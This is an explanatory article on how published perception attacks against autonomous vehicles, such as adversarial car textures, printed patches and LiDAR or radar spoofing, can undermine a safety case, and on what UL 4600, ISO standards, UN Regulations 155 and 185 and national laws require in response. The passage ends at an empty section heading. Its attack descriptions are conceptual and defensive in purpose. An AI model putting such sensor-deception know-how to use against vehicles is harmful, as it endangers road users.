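# Keeping autonomous vehicle safety cases current as new perception attacks are published

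## How a published attack can undermine an autonomous vehicle's safety case

Companies that run driverless vehicles commonly explain why they consider them safe in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Much of that argument depends on what the vehicle's cameras, radar and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses) reliably detect. Security researchers keep publishing ways to deceive these sensors, and a new paper can show that a statement in the safety case is false even though nobody has altered the vehicle. Someone then has to work out whether the paper applies to the vehicles on the road and, if so, what to do.

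### The driving system and its perception chain

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated operating conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and times. These conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD). In SAE International's *Definitions for Terms Related to Automated Driving Systems Reference Architecture*, the term ADS covers levels 3 to 5 of the industry's 0-to-5 scale of automation. A human driver can decide not to set off in a storm, but an ADS has to enforce its own limits, as Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. It also needs a safe response when conditions change abruptly mid-trip.

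An autonomous vehicle uses a chain of processing steps to decide how to drive. Sensors produce images, 3D point clouds and radar returns. Detection software picks out objects in these data, fusion combines the results from different sensors, and tracking follows each object over time to estimate where it is heading. Planning then chooses a path and a speed. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of attacks on perception, describes the weak point of this design as each module's reliance on correct output from the one before it. If detection misses a parked car, the planner cannot account for it when choosing a path.

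Fusion is the main protection against a single bad sensor. Early fusion merges raw or lightly processed data before the software has identified any objects. Late fusion lets each sensor's software produce its own list of objects and then compares the lists. Gupta and Passerone (2026) note in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* that late fusion makes cross-checking easier, while early fusion allows a disturbance in one sensor's data to spread into the shared picture. However, late fusion loses some of the benefit of interpreting the sensors' data jointly.

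### Perception attacks

A perception attack deliberately makes a vehicle's sensors or perception software misread its surroundings, without breaking into its computers. Some attacks put stickers, printed patches or whole-surface textures on objects or signs so that camera software misreads a sign, overlooks a vehicle or misjudges a distance. Others use projected or pulsed light to add patterns to the camera image, sometimes ones that people cannot see, so that the software reports things that are not there or misreads a sign. LiDAR spoofing adds false points to the sensor's 3D picture or removes real objects from it, usually with a laser aimed at the sensor. Radar spoofing uses radio signals to produce false range or speed readings.

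Gupta and Passerone rate the capability an attacker needs for these attacks as low for cameras, where a printed patch may be enough; medium for LiDAR, where it takes a calibrated laser; and medium to high for radar, where it takes programmable radio equipment.

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2025, selected from 124 candidates, and sorted the attacks in them into 20 methods. Most of the papers cover attacks on a single type of sensor, and only a few cover attacks on sensor fusion. A company that finds no published attack on its fusion design should therefore treat that as limited evidence that the design is secure, since few people have tried to attack fusion.

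### What a safety case contains

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, gives the most widely cited definition of a safety case. It is a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Koopman and Widen trace the wording to Def Stan 00-56, a British defence standard.

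Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the standards organisation, began work on UL 4600, its safety standard for autonomous vehicles, after a talk at one of its events in April 2018, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. A month earlier, an Uber test vehicle had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. UL published the first edition on 1 April 2020. The standard prescribes no sensors or tests because, as its lead technical contributor Philip Koopman put it, "We're standardizing the safety case." It consists largely of a very long list of things a developer might forget. It also sets no acceptable level of risk, so the company that writes the safety case has to define "safe" and defend the definition. The standard requires an independent assessor, who may work for the developer, according to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions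 for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. The third edition, from March 2023, added trucks. The safety case approach has since spread to the first global UN regulation for driverless systems, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted in June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Perception attacks don't fit neatly into either safety engineering or computer security, because no component breaks and no intruder enters the network. The scope clause of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition of UL 4600, covers physical attacks, with damage to sensors as its example, but leaves most details of information security to other documents. A company's safety and security teams could easily each assume that the other is reading the attack papers.

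The relevant parts of a safety case are its claims, evidence, argument and assumptions. A claim is a statement that must be true for the argument to hold. Evidence, such as test results or an analysis, supports a claim directly. The argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to claims, and smaller claims to larger ones. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), calls an assumption an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", meaning that the argument relies on it without any attempt to prove it. Goal Structuring Notation, which SCSC maintains, is a common way of drawing safety cases as diagrams. Placing two smaller claims under a larger one in such a diagram asserts that the truth of the two is enough to establish the larger, but does not prove it.

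In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, Wagner and Carlan (2024) distinguish valid arguments from sound ones. An argument is valid if its premises, once granted, give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. An attack paper typically shows that a premise is false but leaves the reasoning intact. The damage is easy to miss because a reviewer who rereads the argument line by line will find that it is still valid.

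### A fictional fleet and its four claims

Consider a fictional company that runs 500 robotaxis. Each has stereo cameras and LiDAR, and together they drive 100,000 km a day, or 200 km per vehicle. Real robotaxis tend to carry more. Gupta and Passerone list 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars for Waymo's sixth-generation system, and a vehicle with radar has a further source to check against. The fictional company's safety case includes these claims:

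- **C1:** The vehicle does not hit obstacles in its path.
- **C2:** Stereo distance to obstacles within 60 m is right to within 2 m.
- **C3:** If one ranging sensor is wrong, fusion with the other corrects it.
- **C4:** Nobody outside the vehicle can make both wrong at once with readily obtained equipment.

C1 is the claim that passengers and regulators care about, and the other three help support it. The planner needs an obstacle's distance to avoid it, and C2 is the claim that the stereo cameras normally measure that distance accurately enough. C3 covers cases where either the cameras or the LiDAR give a wrong distance while the other is right. If both are wrong at once, fusion has no correct distance to use, and C4 rules out deliberate interference as a cause of this. Accidental causes that could degrade both sensors, such as heavy fog, need their own claims, as do the LiDAR's accuracy,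 the planner and the brakes.

C2 has less slack than it seems to. A stereo camera finds the same point in its left and right images and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is

Z = f × B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the separation of the two cameras and d the shift in pixels. Take a pair 0.5 m apart with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. An obstacle at 60 m produces a shift of about 17 pixels, and a matching error of just over half a pixel is enough to move the estimate by 2 m. At 10 m the shift is 100 pixels, and the same 2 m error takes a mismatch of about 17 pixels. Anything that confuses the matching software will therefore break C2 first at long range, where the vehicle most needs early warning.

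The company can measure C2 on a test track, and it can check C3 by feeding the software deliberate faults. C4 is harder to support because it depends on what other people know, what equipment they can buy and how well they can aim it. The company can search the literature and hire a team to attempt an attack, but if neither turns up a workable method, that evidence can go out of date.

### How the case can fail while the vehicle stays the same

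An attack paper can reveal that a claim in a safety case was weaker than anyone thought. It can also make an attack more likely.

Work on stereo vision illustrates the first. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, designed a texture that covers a whole car and leads stereo software to give the car the same depth as the background, and tested it on five stereo models. In system-level runs with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, the vehicle under attack failed to avoid the textured car in 62 to 76 per cent of runs, depending on the stereo model, against none with ordinary paint. The physical evidence is much thinner, consisting of 300 image pairs of a 1:30 scale model photographed with two iPhones. *DepthVanish* (2025) adds that printed patches also misled a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense, in real-world conditions. Neither result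 comes from the fictional company's cameras. But C2 as worded makes no exception for cars with unusual paint, so if the attack does carry over, C2 had this weakness from the first day of service and the papers only revealed it.

C1 could still hold, because under C3 the LiDAR will correct the cameras. The argument now depends more on C3 and C4, and there is research on those too. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) tested whether both sensors could be made to show the same nonexistent object. They inserted matching false pedestrians and cars into the camera images and LiDAR data of 400 recorded scenes, at distances of 20 to 40 m, and the perception software accepted 342 of them, or 85.5 per cent.

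That figure has limits because Khan and Hasan edited the data directly and built no attack hardware. They assumed the hardest part, which is getting two separate devices to deceive two sensors on a moving vehicle, at the same spot and within tens of milliseconds. The experiment therefore does not settle whether the readily obtained equipment that C4 concerns would be enough. The attack also creates a phantom object, which might make a robotaxi brake hard for nothing. That is dangerous, but it is a different failure from hitting a real obstacle, and C1 as worded does not cover it. The study does undermine the idea that agreement between two sensors proves by itself that an object is real. Khan and Hasan also cite earlier work on single 3D-printed objects designed to fool camera and LiDAR together. These may challenge C4 more seriously, since 3D printers are easy to buy and a single object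 needs no synchronising.

A paper can also change how people behave. UL 4600 treats risk as a combination of how probable a loss is and how severe, and a company may rate an attack as very improbable because few people know how to carry it out. A published method, especially one with code or a parts list, removes some of that protection. Suppose the company had expected a given kind of interference once in 100 million km. At 100,000 km a day, the fleet would meet it about once every 1,000 days. If publication made it ten times as common, the interval would fall to 100 days. It is hard to know in advance whether publication would have an effect anywhere near that size, and a laboratory success is weak evidence of how many people would bother to copy it. Cheaper equipment can also change the odds, so C4 could become false without any new paper.

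A published attack produces no fault code, release note or expansion plan to prompt a revision of the safety case. Most other reasons for revision come with an event inside the company. When a lens wears or a camera slips out of alignment, maintenance checks may find the change. They can also misclassify it, since *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) studies scratches that look like ordinary damage but shift the software's depth estimates, so a mechanic could log an attack as wear. A software update has a release date, and the safety case must show adequate testing for each one, as UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking* explains. New roads enter the ODD because the company decided to serve them. Automated tools do not solve the problem of published attacks by themselves. According to *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), frameworks for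 continuous monitoring depend on triggers specified in advance and do not handle changes in context, and a paper at a security conference is such a change.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the reasoning that connects the two. The texture that Zhao and colleagues designed may be a defeater for C2.

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity tied to a claim, with a threshold that, if crossed, shows the claim is false. The evidence supporting a claim mostly dates from before an assessment, as Wagner and Carlan explain, whereas an SPI is used to monitor for signs that the claim has failed.

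A living safety case is one that the company revises throughout the vehicle's service life as the vehicle, the evidence or the threats change. Some standards and laws now require this. Wagner and Carlan warn that without these revisions, a safety case soon goes out of date and gives a false sense of safety.

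## What standards and laws require after vehicles are deployed

No standard or law covered here explicitly requires a manufacturer to reassess vehicles in service when an attack is published, but several can still lead to a reassessment. The strongest binding duty is in UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity. Manufacturers must watch for new threats after sale and check that their protections still work. However, the regulation concerns threats to vehicle electronics, which may not include a car painted to confuse another vehicle's cameras. Rules on driving safety cover a missed obstacle whatever the cause, but most of their reporting duties apply only after a collision or some other event on the road.

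Three of the instruments are voluntary standards: UL 4600, ISO/SAE 21434 on cybersecurity engineering, and ISO 21448 on hazards that arise without any part failing. A manufacturer takes on their duties by choosing to follow them or by promising a customer or regulator that it will. The rest are laws, or UN rules that countries turn into law. In many countries, including EU members, an authority must approve each vehicle type before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly acts afterwards.

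The table shows the requirements as of December 2026. "Occurrence" is the UN and EU term for a safety-relevant event in service, such as a collision.

| Instrument and status | Trigger, and whether a paper alone meets it | Who must act, and by when | Reporting | Attacks that touch no vehicle electronics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 (voluntary) | Anything that undermines the safety case; a credible paper can | Company; no fixed deadline | None to authorities | Probably covered, as physical attacks |
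| ISO/SAE 21434 (voluntary) | Security information that matches the company's own criteria; a paper can | Company; no fixed deadline | None to authorities | Doubtful |
| ISO 21448 (voluntary) | Signs in service of an unknown hazard; a paper alone probably does not | Company; no fixed deadline | None to authorities | Only if the same effect can arise without an attacker |
| UN Regulation 155 (binding where applied) | New cyber threats and vulnerabilities; a paper can | Manufacturer; "reasonable timeframe" | At least yearly | Doubtful for printed or painted objects |
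| UN Regulation 185 (in force from about 30 January 2027) | Occurrences, for reports; a paper alone starts none | Manufacturer; speed depends on severity | Prompt, short-term and periodic | Covered if they cause an occurrence |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 (binding only through national law) | As Regulation 185 | As national law provides | As national law provides | As Regulation 185 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (binding) | Occurrences, for reports; a paper alone starts none | Manufacturer; at once, within a month or yearly | To approval authorities and others | Probably covered, as false or missed detection |
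| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (binding, partly implemented) | Failure to keep driving safely and legally; a paper matters if it shows this | Authorised self-driving entity; deadlines still to come | Details still to come | Covered; the cause is irrelevant |
| US defect and recall law (binding) | A safety-related defect; a paper matters if it reveals one | Manufacturer; five working days from determination | To NHTSA, then owners | Untested |
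| NHTSA crash-reporting order (binding) | A crash; a paper alone never does | Named companies; five days or monthly | To NHTSA | Covered if they cause a crash |
| China's GB 44721:2026 (binding for new types from 1 July 2027) | Probably close to Regulation 26 | Manufacturer | Probably close to Regulation 26 | Probably close to Regulation 26 |

### Voluntary standards

Under UL 4600, a company has to collect data from vehicles in service, find the cause when a safety performance indicator (SPI) crosses its threshold, and keep the safety case consistent with what it learns. Field feedback starts with the fleet's own data, so a paper does not trigger it. But the duty to keep the safety case consistent covers knowledge from any source, and a company that knows a premise of its safety case is false can no longer call the argument sound. A company that claims to conform to UL 4600 therefore has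 to reassess its safety case when a credible paper is published. The standard sets no deadline in days and requires no report to an authority, so the independent assessor may be the first to notice a lapse.

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, contains the most complete procedure for handling a newly published attack paper. The company collects security information from internal and external sources, which can include researchers. It compares each item with its own list of triggers, such as the names of its components and suppliers. An item that matches becomes a cybersecurity event, and the company evaluates whether the event reveals a weakness in the product. If it does, the company conducts a vulnerability analysis to determine whether an attacker could exploit that weakness. The company must then either treat the risk or record why it judged the weakness not to be exploitable.

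Whether a new paper prompts a review of the safety case depends a lot on the triggers in the company's written process. Zhao and colleagues tested their car texture on five stereo models from the research literature. A company that searches only for the product names of its own cameras would discard their paper at the first step while still following its process.

Vulnerability analysis can also account for the change in risk when an attack is published. One rating method in the standard's annexes scores an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment it requires. A paper with working code lowers the expertise and knowledge required, which raises the attack's feasibility rating. A company that rated the attack only during development will keep using the old score unless something makes it rate the attack again.

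The standard covers the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. That scope fits LiDAR interference reasonably well but is a poor fit for a textured car parked at the roadside, because the robotaxi's cameras record the car correctly and the software then misinterprets it.

ISO 21448 covers this kind of error, in which the sensors and software work as designed and the result is still dangerous. During the operation phase, it requires a company to monitor its fleet for hazards and triggering conditions (circumstances that expose a weakness in the design) that were not identified before release, evaluate them, and reduce the risk where necessary. However, the standard excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use.

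If a delivery firm wraps its vans in a pattern that happens to confuse stereo matching, the pattern is a triggering condition and ISO 21448 applies. The standard arguably doesn't apply if somebody prints the same pattern on a van to cause a crash, even though the robotaxi has the same chance of hitting either van. A company can avoid the argument about intent by treating the pattern as a triggering condition in both cases, because C2 in the fictional safety case concerns distance and has no exception for malice.

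### UN Regulation 155

Much of the ISO/SAE 21434 procedure is compulsory in countries that apply Regulation 155. The EU, for example, applies the regulation to new cars, vans, trucks and buses. A manufacturer needs approval for each vehicle type and a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, which is valid for at most three years.

Most of the duties after sale are in paragraph 7. The manufacturer must have processes to monitor for, detect and respond to cyberattacks, threats and vulnerabilities that affect its vehicle types. It must also assess whether its existing protections still work against new ones, and keep its risk assessment current. Monitoring must be continual and include vehicles already registered, using their data and logs. These duties apply even if no attack has succeeded, so a paper that describes a new vulnerability in a vehicle type, even one from a laboratory,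 is enough to start an assessment.

When a threat requires a response, the manufacturer must mitigate it within a "reasonable timeframe", which the regulation doesn't define in days. At least once a year, the manufacturer must also report the outcome of its monitoring to the approval authority or its technical service (a testing body that works for the authority) and confirm that its protections still work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can demand a remedy and may withdraw the certificate.

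If a paper appeared the day after the fictional company filed its annual report, its 500 robotaxis could drive about 36 million km before the next report was due. The regulation calls for more frequent reports "if relevant", but the manufacturer is the first to judge relevance.

Whether the regulation covers perception attacks depends on its definition of cybersecurity and on Annex 5, which lists threats that manufacturers must consider. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. Annex 5 includes interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. This example supports including other physical ways to make a sensor report false information, because the magnet requires no network connection or malicious code.

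The argument that Annex 5 covers perception attacks is strongest for a laser aimed at a LiDAR or a radio signal aimed at a radar, since both put false signals into an electronic component. Light projected into a camera is similar. Stickers, printed patches and painted cars are harder to include because they alter the scene rather than the sensor. A manufacturer could argue that the scene isn't an electronic component, and an authority could reply that the perception software is part of one and that the attacker has manipulated its input. Annex 5 is unclear on this point, but manufacturers must also consider relevant threats that it does not list.

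GRVA, the working party on automated and connected vehicles under the UN's vehicle forum (WP.29), approved Supplement 4 to Regulation 155 at its session of 14 to 18 September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The session record describes the supplement only as clarifying the regulation's scope. It doesn't indicate that the clarification concerns painted objects, so a manufacturer shouldn't count on the supplement to resolve the question either way. The supplement also needs a final vote by WP.29.

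When a manufacturer fixes a problem with new software, UN Regulation 156 on software updates also applies. Before releasing the update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects safety or any approved system, and must go back to the authority if the approval needs extending. A quick fix for a perception attack can therefore require its own evidence.

### When the 2026 UN rules take effect

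On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted two sets of rules for automated driving that have largely the same technical content. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a 1998 agreement that also suits countries without an approval system, such as the United States. The press has reported different dates for their entry into force, partly by confusing the two.

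Regulation 185 will enter into force about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement object. The notification issued by the United Nations (2026) on 30 July gives them six months to do so, and the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force on the day that period ends. It binds nobody before then, and on that date it will not bind countries that have notified their disagreement or their intention not to apply it yet. Connected Automated Driving reported that the rules would take effect about a month after adoption, which is wrong for Regulation 185.

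GTR 26, the global regulation for autonomous vehicles, places no duty on a manufacturer until a country adopts it. It entered the registry of the 1998 agreement on 24 June, with votes in favour from the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom among others, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). All About Industries' *UN Releases Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles*, published before the vote, expected the regulation to take effect immediately, which is true only in a formal sense. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start bringing some or all of a GTR into its national rules, and that a signatory that concludes it cannot do so gives written notice of the reason.

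Anyone quoting these rules should check the version. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation 185 consists of ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137 with changes in WP.29-199-07. Those changes renumbered paragraphs and amended the requirements on fallback and data recording, so citations from the drafts of early 2026 may point to the wrong place. GTR 26 consists of ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139 with changes in WP.29-199-08, and its numbering differs from that of Regulation 185. For example, corrections now before GRVA would replace references to paragraph 7.3.1.13 in GTR 26 with 5.3.1.13, because the text had carried over the numbers used in Regulation 185.

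### What the 2026 UN rules require in service

Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, vans, trucks and some light vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation's co-chair from Japan told WP.29 in March 2026 that the new rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. Attack papers matter more under such rules because they can show that a claim in the safety case is false, and the case then no longer supports the approval in the same way. A new paper would not change the result of a braking test the vehicle had already passed.

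The safety management system is the set of processes a manufacturer uses to find and control risks from development to the end of service, and authorities audit these processes. The safety case must show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which summarises the January draft. In its comments on the draft, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) said the two requirements together reflect an understanding that documenting safety once is not enough, and that structured processes must keep safety claims valid as systems change.

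That reading only indirectly supports a duty to respond to attack papers. Consumer Reports had in mind software updates and expanded operating domains, which change the vehicle or its use. Applying the same reasoning to an unchanged vehicle is a further step, but a reasonable one, because a risk management process that ignored a published way to cause collisions would be hard to defend in an audit. However, an auditor might not find a paragraph requiring the manufacturer to review attack research.

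The reporting duties have clearer triggers. Consumer Reports describes three levels in the draft, which are timely notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry association, reviewed a draft whose thresholds included injuries that needed medical attention and damage that required a tow. The Alliance objected that the injury threshold could cover someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. It also pointed out that a trivial bump can leave an automated vehicle undrivable by causing minor sensor damage.

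For perception attacks, these thresholds are more likely to miss events than to catch too many. If a robotaxi brakes hard for a phantom pedestrian and nobody is hurt, the event may appear only as part of a trend in a periodic report, or not at all. A published attack that hasn't caused an event on the road doesn't have to be reported.

The wording of the central definition, "critical occurrence", is still under discussion. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK submitted a list of drafting problems in October 2026. The UK considers the definition logically inconsistent, and it also listed undefined units and unclear interaction between the thresholds and the broader categories of reportable event. In a separate paper, the UK identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessment, so a manufacturer could have a duty that no authority has instructions to check.

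In April 2026, the European Commission proposed removing the word "expected" from the explanation of how reportable occurrences relate to the safety management system, to avoid implying an obligation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The passage links monitoring and analysis to system updates and continuous improvement. The proposal suggests at least some drafters did not want this explanation to create a duty of its own, so a company should be cautious about citing it as one.

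A guidance document, WP.29-200-11, went before WP.29's session of 16 to 20 November 2026. It covers the safety management system, the structure of the safety case and monitoring after deployment, and is meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply both sets of rules in the same way. It adds no obligations, but it can influence what an auditor accepts as good evidence.

Regulation 185 does not replace Regulation 155. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* describes cybersecurity under the new framework as a responsibility that lasts for the vehicle's whole service life, in line with Regulations 155 and 156. AUTOCRYPT sells automotive security products, so it benefits from a broad reading of the rules. Still, a manufacturer that needs approval under both regulations will have to keep two management systems consistent, and the safety case is the natural place to connect them.

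### The European Union

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding EU rules for fully automated vehicles that carry passengers or goods in predefined areas or between fixed points, and for automated parking. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The manufacturer must have a safety management system and document that the automated driving system (ADS) is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime, which the regulation defines as the period when the system is available on the vehicle.

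The regulation distinguishes in-service monitoring from in-service reporting. Monitoring covers data that the manufacturer collects and "data from other sources" about how safely the ADS performs in the field. A published experiment might count as another source, although "in the field" suggests evidence from real traffic. Reporting covers data that the manufacturer gives to authorities. Under the 2022 text, the manufacturer must notify them of critical occurrences without delay, report within a month on certain problems it must remedy, and report every year on performance in service. The annual report must also explain how the manufacturer dealt with any significant new safety problem. If the manufacturer concluded from an attack paper that its vehicles had such a problem, it could hardly leave the problem out of the report, but this depends on the manufacturer reaching that conclusion.

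The EU definition of operational safety is better suited than Regulation 155 to attacks that touch no electronics. It covers hazards that occur without any system fault, such as false and missed detections, and extends to reasonably foreseeable misuse by other road users. A textured car that stereo cameras fail to locate correctly would be a missed detection in the ordinary sense. Whether a deliberate attack counts as foreseeable misuse is debatable, but it is easier to argue that it does once someone has published the method.

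The definition of unreasonable risk limits the effect of this, because it compares the vehicles' overall risk with that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. Suppose that human taxi drivers have one injury crash per million km and the fictional robotaxis have half as many. Suppose also that publication has raised the rate of interference to once in 10 million km, and that every case causes an injury crash. This adds 0.1 crashes per million km, and the total of 0.6 is still well below the human figure. The risk would not count as unreasonable, even though C4 had become false. An average can also hide concentrated danger, since an attacker who chose one busy junction would put the people there at far higher risk.

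Regulation 2018/858, the EU's general law on vehicle approval, fills some of the gap. It requires a manufacturer to inform the authorities immediately if its vehicle presents a serious risk, even if no collision has occurred. But the manufacturer again has to evaluate a paper on a new attack before it can know whether it has something to report.

### The United Kingdom

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, normally the company that developed the system. This entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test, which requires that it can drive itself safely and legally. The test concerns how the vehicle drives, so it makes no difference whether an attack touches the vehicle's electronics.

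If a paper showed that a vehicle could no longer drive safely in its approved locations, the entity's responsibility would therefore apply immediately. The government can demand information, issue compliance notices, impose fines, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act also makes it an offence in some circumstances to withhold safety information or give false information, so an entity would take a legal risk by withholding an internal analysis that confirmed an attack.

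Gardner (2026), writing for the law firm Shoosmiths in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, says the Act still needs secondary legislation and guidance on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring in use. He expects the UK to draw on the UN rules for its technical requirements. If it also copies their reporting triggers, the law could impose a broad duty to stay safe but require only a narrow range of problems to be reported.

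### The United States

US law has no general requirement for a safety case or for continual monitoring of threats. Its main tool after sale is the recall. A manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety-related defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days, then notify owners and provide a free remedy. NHTSA holds that a company can't postpone the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion that the facts already support.

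It is uncertain whether weakness to a perception attack is a defect. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court found a defect where a part has a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures from foreseeable abuse by owners. An attack that exists only in a paper has caused no failures in service, and an attack by a stranger is not abuse by an owner. However, the law defines vehicle safety by unreasonable risk of accidents, and a risk can be unreasonable before anyone has been hurt. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in 2015 after researchers remotely controlled a Jeep, though the company maintained that it had found no defect. That attack went through the vehicle's electronics, so the recall is weak precedent for attacks that use stickers or paint.

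Crash reporting has a much narrower trigger. NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. Under the 2025 version, they must report serious crashes involving an ADS within five days and less serious ones monthly. They generally don't have to report near misses, and they never have to report published attacks. Consumer Reports wants crash reports to include whether the ADS had left its ODD, whether a relevant system had failed, and how far the fleet had driven. These additions would help investigators, but none would require companies to report a threat that has not yet caused a crash.

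In March, NHTSA (2026) asked for a three-year extension of the order's "currently approved" collection of information. Its later request, made after fourteen comments, sought to reinstate a "previously approved" collection. The change suggests that the order's paperwork approval had lapsed in between. A company should confirm the order's status and keep reporting in the meantime.

On 31 July 2026, NHTSA published *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, which opened a docket for draft chapters of new voluntary guidance. The chapters will eventually replace federal guidance from 2017, and NHTSA will take comments for at least a year. Possible chapters include the safety case, safety management systems, and continuous safety monitoring after deployment. None of the listed chapter titles refers to cybersecurity, which was one of the twelve elements of the 2017 guidance.

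NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity best practices address perception attacks more directly than any of the binding rules. They recommend that manufacturers consider sensor manipulation, including altered road signs, blinded cameras, and jamming or spoofing of LiDAR and radar. These practices are also voluntary, but a manufacturer that ignored them would find it hard to claim later that such an attack was unforeseeable.

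US adoption of GTR 26 would add a safety case and wider reporting, but it faces legal obstacles. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported ratifying the GTR but argued that NHTSA has no statutory authority to review a safety case before deployment. It prefers documentation rules and audits. Consumer Reports, by contrast, worries that safety cases could become attestations that nobody outside the company reviews.

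### China

China published its mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to level 3 and level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles, from 1 July 2027 for new vehicle types and from 1 July 2028 for all types. China's representative told GRVA in January that the national rules drew on the draft GTR and added more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard is therefore likely to treat attack papers much as GTR 26 does, but manufacturers need to check the Chinese text for stricter duties.

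China's mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, follows much the same model as Regulation 155. The country's recall regulations require a manufacturer that learns its vehicles may have a defect to investigate immediately and report the result. Because a possible defect is enough, a convincing paper could trigger this duty sooner than the equivalent US duty, provided that the weakness it describes counts as an unreasonable danger arising from the design.

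### Where safety reporting and security monitoring fail to meet

Suppose two papers appear on the same day, one describing a laser that makes obstacles disappear from LiDAR data and the other a car texture that causes false readings from stereo cameras. The fictional company's security team logs the first under Regulation 155 because the laser interferes with a sensor. It passes the second to the safety team because the texture doesn't interfere with any electronics. The safety team's procedure starts only after an occurrence, and there hasn't been one. Both teams have followed their rules, and no one has re-examined C2.

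Information can also fail to pass from the safety team to the security team. If the texture later contributes to a collision, the safety team will report the collision as an occurrence, perhaps with a missed detection as the cause. Unless someone suspects interference, the security team may never see the report, and the company could confirm in its next annual statement under Regulation 155 that its protections remain effective.

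Legal exposure gives companies another reason not to investigate published attacks. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that safety cases, management records and occurrence reports together create extensive evidence that opponents could obtain in US lawsuits. It wants to prevent internal safety analyses from being used as admissions. The concern is understandable, because a written finding that a published attack works on the fleet would help anyone injured in a later crash sue the company. But without such records, a company would have trouble showing a regulator that it had looked at the paper describing the attack.

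The European Commission proposed changes in October 2026 that could narrow the gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they would add leading safety performance indicators to Regulation 185 and GTR 26, set objective criteria for occurrence classes, and require a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Leading indicators measure precursors such as near misses, so they would give earlier warning than crash reports. The Commission has studied some candidates on recorded driving data. However, the indicators would reflect only events on the road, so a newly published attack would not affect them until someone used it.

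Another of the Commission's proposals, which bears more directly on published papers, calls for explicit feedback from findings to corrective action and review of the approval. If "findings" includes assessments of published research, the authority that approved a vehicle could reconsider the approval before any crash. If the word covers only what emerges from monitoring and reporting in service, a published attack such as the textured car would not count. The final wording will decide which meaning applies, and a brief mention of credible external evidence would be enough to include published research.

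Neither change is imminent. The UN group responsible for the rules planned its first meeting on the second phase for December 2026 in The Hague, and its initial work plan runs to 2028. GRVA has also set up workshops on how to apply Regulation 185 and GTR 26, the first of which was held on 15 October 2026. Participants can submit questions, and the workshops can recommend changes. A manufacturer or authority could ask there whether a published attack requires a review of the safety case.

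## Finding new attack research and deciding which papers matter

A company can respond to an attack paper only if someone there reads it and recognises that it is relevant to the fleet. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor for new threats but lets them choose where to look. Papers on perception attacks are published in several research fields, often don't name a vehicle maker, and in many cases aren't relevant to a given fleet.

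### Where attack research appears

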